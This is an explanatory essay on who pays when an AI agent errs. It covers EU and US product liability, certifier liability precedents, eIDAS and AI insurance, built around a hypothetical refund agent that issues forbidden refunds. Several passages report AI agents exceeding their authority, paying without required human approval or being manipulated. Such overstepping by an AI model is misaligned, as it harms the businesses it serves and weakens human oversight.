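The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Since few customers could do this for a language model, the directive makes proof easier in several ways. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which may include test records, and must presume a defect if the vendor fails to comply. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Losing a certificate based on a voluntary standard would not by itself trigger this presumption, because the standard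 is not a mandatory requirement.

The presumption for complex technology may matter most for AI agents. If proving the case would be excessively difficult for technical reasons, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. Under the preamble, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions, and a good certificate would be most useful for doing so. A large, failure-free test on dangerous products is evidence that the agent was not generally prone to giving such advice. It is weaker evidence about the answer that preceded the fire, for which an attested log of that conversation would be better.

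A certificate is less useful for the development risk defense, under which a vendor escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A clean result from one firm does not show that nobody could have found the defect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of how countries are adopting the rules, also reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defense.

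The vendor also cannot rely on an old certificate after an update. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It loses this defense if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided these were within its control. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and a fraudster's part in the harm does not reduce what it owes.

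A shop that edits its agent may take on some of these duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Letting a refund agent give repair advice might count as a substantial modification because it changes both the agent's purpose and the risk, whereas correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would be unlikely to.

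### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. When Reed Smith surveyed the 27 member states less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. The Bundestag adopted Germany's law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Where a country has not yet passed its law, an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

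A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules that require fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped claimants recover purely financial losses where national law compensates them. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

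*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which the European Parliament was divided over whether to revive the proposed AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared a faulty AI system to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Act does little for someone seeking compensation, because it mainly sets duties for providers and lets regulators penalize them. The charger comparison is also slightly awkward, because the new product rules already cover software that starts a fire. The case for a new law is stronger for losses those rules leave out, such as lost money and discrimination.

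### The position in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal statute for AI agents, so courts apply older law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The firm thinks courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor and expects them to ask instead whether the company that deployed it authorized its conduct. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

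California has written part of this into law, PYMNTS reports. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who built, changed or used an AI system from blaming the AI itself. The law does not make them automatically liable, and the person suing must still prove, for instance, that the shop was negligent.

Vendors can also face claims. A court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI under product liability and negligence theories. Neither case has produced a final judgment that a vendor must pay for an agent's mistake.

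For forbidden refunds, the shop's contract with the vendor will probably matter more than any of this. Under American tort law, a business often can't recover purely financial losses from a product that disappointed it, so it has to rely on its contract. The shop can claim for a 3% failure rate if the contract promises at most 1%, but it will probably recover nothing if the contract provides the agent "as is". Frankfurt Kurnit warns that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by the party that designed or controlled the agent.

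Permission is a separate problem. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to the access, but Amazon had not. The case is before a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, the shop could presumably block customers' own agents from logging in to request refunds. That would also keep out a kind of traffic the November test didn't cover.

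### Whom the certifier must answer to

If the testing firm was careless, the shop can sue it for breach of contract, normally up to whatever limit the contract sets. The firm's duty to people who never hired it, such as the shop's bank or another shop that sees the certificate online, is less clear. The European product rules apply to manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses, but not to a firm that only tests an agent, so people who relied on a bad certificate need some other legal ground for a claim.

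Courts have faced the same question about accountants. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would use them to borrow money. The company was insolvent, and the auditors had missed more than $700,000 of invented sales. Ultramares, which had lent money after seeing the certified balance sheet, sued the auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

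Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, the same court had decided the other way. A seller of beans hired public weighers, who weighed them bag by bag and gave the buyer a copy of their certificate. The weight was wrong, and the buyer overpaid. The court held the weighers liable because they had known exactly who would rely on the certificate and for what purpose. Many American courts now use a rule somewhere between the two, under which the duty extends to a limited group that the issuer knows will receive the information.

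The shop is in the position of the bean buyer, even if the vendor pays for the test. A bank may be in a similar position if the testing firm knows the bank will use the certificate to decide whether to lend to the shop. Somebody who finds the certificate on the vendor's website is closer to the plaintiff in Ultramares. The testing firm should therefore name the people who may rely on the certificate, both to limit its own liability and so that everyone else knows they need their own assurance.

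Cardozo still sent the fraud claim against the accountants back for a new trial, partly because they had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. Someone who claims to know a fact can't escape liability by saying that they believed it. The testing firm's riskiest statement may therefore be "we drew 300 requests at random", even though it looks harmless beside the 1% bound. If the vendor supplied a file and the firm only assumed that its contents were random, the firm has to say so in the certificate.

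### When people are injured

American courts have been more willing to let strangers sue a certifier over physical injuries. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and the injured man sued Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design. A federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss his negligence claim against the laboratory.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligent misrepresentation over the seal the magazine lent to products advertised in its pages. Zayda Hanberry had bought shoes that carried the seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and been hurt. She said that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that the magazine had tested them carelessly or not at all. The court held that her claim could proceed, although she had never dealt with the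 publisher, because the publisher profited by encouraging people to rely on its seal.

The court refused to go further and hold the publisher liable without fault. The seal implied at most that someone had examined a sample and found the design and materials satisfactory, so the publisher should not have to pay for one badly made pair. This reasoning fits a failure within the bound well, because the refund firm also tested a sample and its certificate states that a few cases may go wrong.

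Both decisions only allowed the claims to continue, so neither court found that the certifier had been careless. But they suggest that a firm takes on more legal risk by certifying an agent to give safety advice than by certifying one to handle refunds, even if the two tests are equally hard to run.

### The breast-implant cases

The largest modern dispute over a certifier's duties concerns TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, as European law required. PIP secretly filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. When PIP collapsed, many of them sued TÜV Rheinland, which replied that PIP had deceived it too and that its job was to assess the quality system, not to test implants.

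Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that a certifier of this kind had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfill its obligations. The court left national law to determine when a certifier that failed to do so must compensate patients.

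National courts have ruled inconsistently. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In 2020 it held in another case that a certifier could be liable to patients under German tort law, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest civil court annulled the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. One disputed point was whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP's purchases of approved silicone did not match its production.

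The refund firm is not a certifier appointed under European medical law, so these rulings do not bind it directly. But the duty to react to warning signs would be a sensible standard for any certifier. If the firm's monitoring score reached 20 and the firm neither warned the shop nor graded more cases, it would be difficult for the firm to defend itself by arguing that the original test was sound. Promising to monitor the agent makes the firm's certificate more useful, but it also creates new ways for the firm to be negligent.

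### Article 13 of eIDAS

The EU's eIDAS regulation already sets liability rules for trust service providers, such as the companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. Under Article 13, a provider is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaching its duties under the regulation. The injured party normally has to prove the negligence. But a qualified provider, which a supervisory body has approved, must prove that it was not negligent.

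Article 13 also says that a provider is not liable for damage from use of its service beyond stated limits, if it told its customers about those limits in advance and third parties can recognize them. The population and expiry fields of the refund certificate would state such limits. A shop that relied on the certificate after January 4, or for a different agent, would have little basis for claiming it had not been told.

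eIDAS usually covers the signature, not the truth of the signed statement. The provider that issued a signing certificate might have to pay if an impostor obtained it in the testing firm's name, but it would have done nothing wrong if the firm used its own key to sign an incorrect failure rate. Amendments in 2024 added electronic attestations of attributes, which can describe an object as well as a person. A lawyer might argue that a behavioral certificate is one, but it is unclear whether an agent's failure rate would count as an attribute of an object. Lawmakers who wanted specific rules for agent certifiers could still borrow Article 13 almost unchanged.

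### Legal protection for certified developers

Some lawmakers would use certificates to protect developers from lawsuits. The best-known proposal is California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have had a defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported it, has since promoted similar schemes under the name "independent verification organizations". In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers if they publish technical information about their models, without requiring a certificate.

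Supporters argue that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for an AI developer, so juries would have to invent a standard after each accident. They say that with a certificate, developers would know in advance what to do and have a reason to pay for outside testing, and specialists could update the rules faster than a legislature could. Under a similar rule in Ohio, a company that follows a recognized cybersecurity framework has a defense against certain lawsuits over data breaches.

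Opponents reply that the protection would deprive injured people of compensation because of a test they had no part in. Developers would also look for the most lenient certifier. Suppose one body requires an agent to handle 300 requests without a failure and another requires only 59, and both certificates give the same protection. An agent that fails on 2% of requests would pass the first test 0.2% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Most developers of mediocre agents would choose the second body, and the first would lose customers until it relaxed its rules. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum test, but it would then have to do much of the technical work that the scheme was meant to leave to private bodies.

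The opponents have the stronger argument as long as the protection is broader than the certified claim. Testing whether an agent issues forbidden refunds gives no reason to protect a vendor whose agent tells people to charge damaged batteries. Under a narrower rule, which would be easier to defend, the certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care over the specific failures tested, under the stated conditions and until the expiry date. The injured person could rebut that presumption by showing that the test was poor or that the developer ignored later warnings. Developers would get less certainty than they want, but the certificate would have to contain real evidence to help them in court.

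### What insurers cover

A shop that cannot recover its losses from anyone else may hope its insurance will pay. Many ordinary policies neither include nor exclude AI agents, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate from a study by AIUC that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in these conventional policies. AIUC earns commission on insurance for agents, so it benefits if businesses doubt their existing cover. But *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?* (Hinton, 2026) cites a RAND study of insurance filings in which the largest group of insurers also neither affirmed nor excluded AI.

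A policy that does not mention AI may help the shop in one dispute and hurt it in another, because each side can argue that the policy was written with its interpretation in mind. Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly. Since January 2026, a standard form from ISO, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, has let them exclude injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. This exclusion would affect the shop's coverage for the battery fire but not for forbidden refunds, since general liability policies do not usually cover a business's own mistaken payments. Other insurers, such as CFC, have instead amended their technology, professional and cyber policies to cover AI expressly.

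Insurers have also started to sell separate cover. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, produces inaccurate output, drifts, or is manipulated, among other triggers (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It may pay for investigating an incident, for certain direct transaction losses, and for claims by third parties. In one of Cowbell's examples, which is similar to the refund agent, an accounts payable agent misreads approval statuses and pays for canceled orders without human sign-off. Cowbell sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally means that state regulators have not approved its terms and that a state guarantee fund won't pay if the insurer fails.

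Such a policy makes more sense for surprises than for failures within the bound. If the agent makes 1,000 forbidden payments a month at an average of $100, an insurer that covered all of them would have to charge more than $100,000 a month. The insurer might also argue that a loss predicted in the certificate was not accidental. A sudden jump to 5% is a better risk to insure, because nobody expects it and the firm's monitoring should stop it quickly.

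Cowbell's underwriters look at how a business monitors its agents, how much authority the agents have, and what controls govern them. The refund certificate has fields for all of these, and underwriters can estimate losses from its bound. But the shop has to keep the information current. If it tells the insurer that it runs a certified agent and then edits the prompt, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. The insurer also faces a risk that no single shop's certificate shows, because one bad update to a model that hundreds of insured shops rent could cause all of them to claim in the same week.

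### Who would pay for the refund agent's mistakes

The AIUC study predicts that when an agent causes a loss, the business will tend to blame the developer, and the developer will reply that the business configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. The table assumes the shop has ordinary contracts with the vendor and the testing firm, and nobody is physically injured.

| Deviation | Who probably pays | Legal ground | Untested in court |
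|---|---|---|---|
| Failure within the bound: the agent refunds $140 for a ruined jacket. | The shop | The shop deployed the agent and accepted the stated rate. It could try to reclaim a mistaken payment from the customer. | Whether a customer may keep a refund that an AI agent approved by mistake |
| Rate above the bound: the agent fails on 3% of requests. | The shop, unless the vendor promised a rate or the testing firm was careless | Breach of contract by the vendor, or negligence by the firm | How a court would treat a 95% bound that turns out to be wrong after a careful test |
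| False statement by the issuer: the vendor chose the 300 "random" requests. | The testing firm, if the shop relied on the statement and lost money as a result | Breach of contract, negligent misrepresentation or, if the firm knew, fraud | Whether another shop that read the certificate online could also claim |
| Use outside the certified conditions: the shop edits the prompt and keeps the agent running. | The shop, or the vendor if it changed the model in breach of its contract | The shop's responsibility for its own system, or breach of contract by the vendor | How large an edit must be before the shop counts as the agent's manufacturer |
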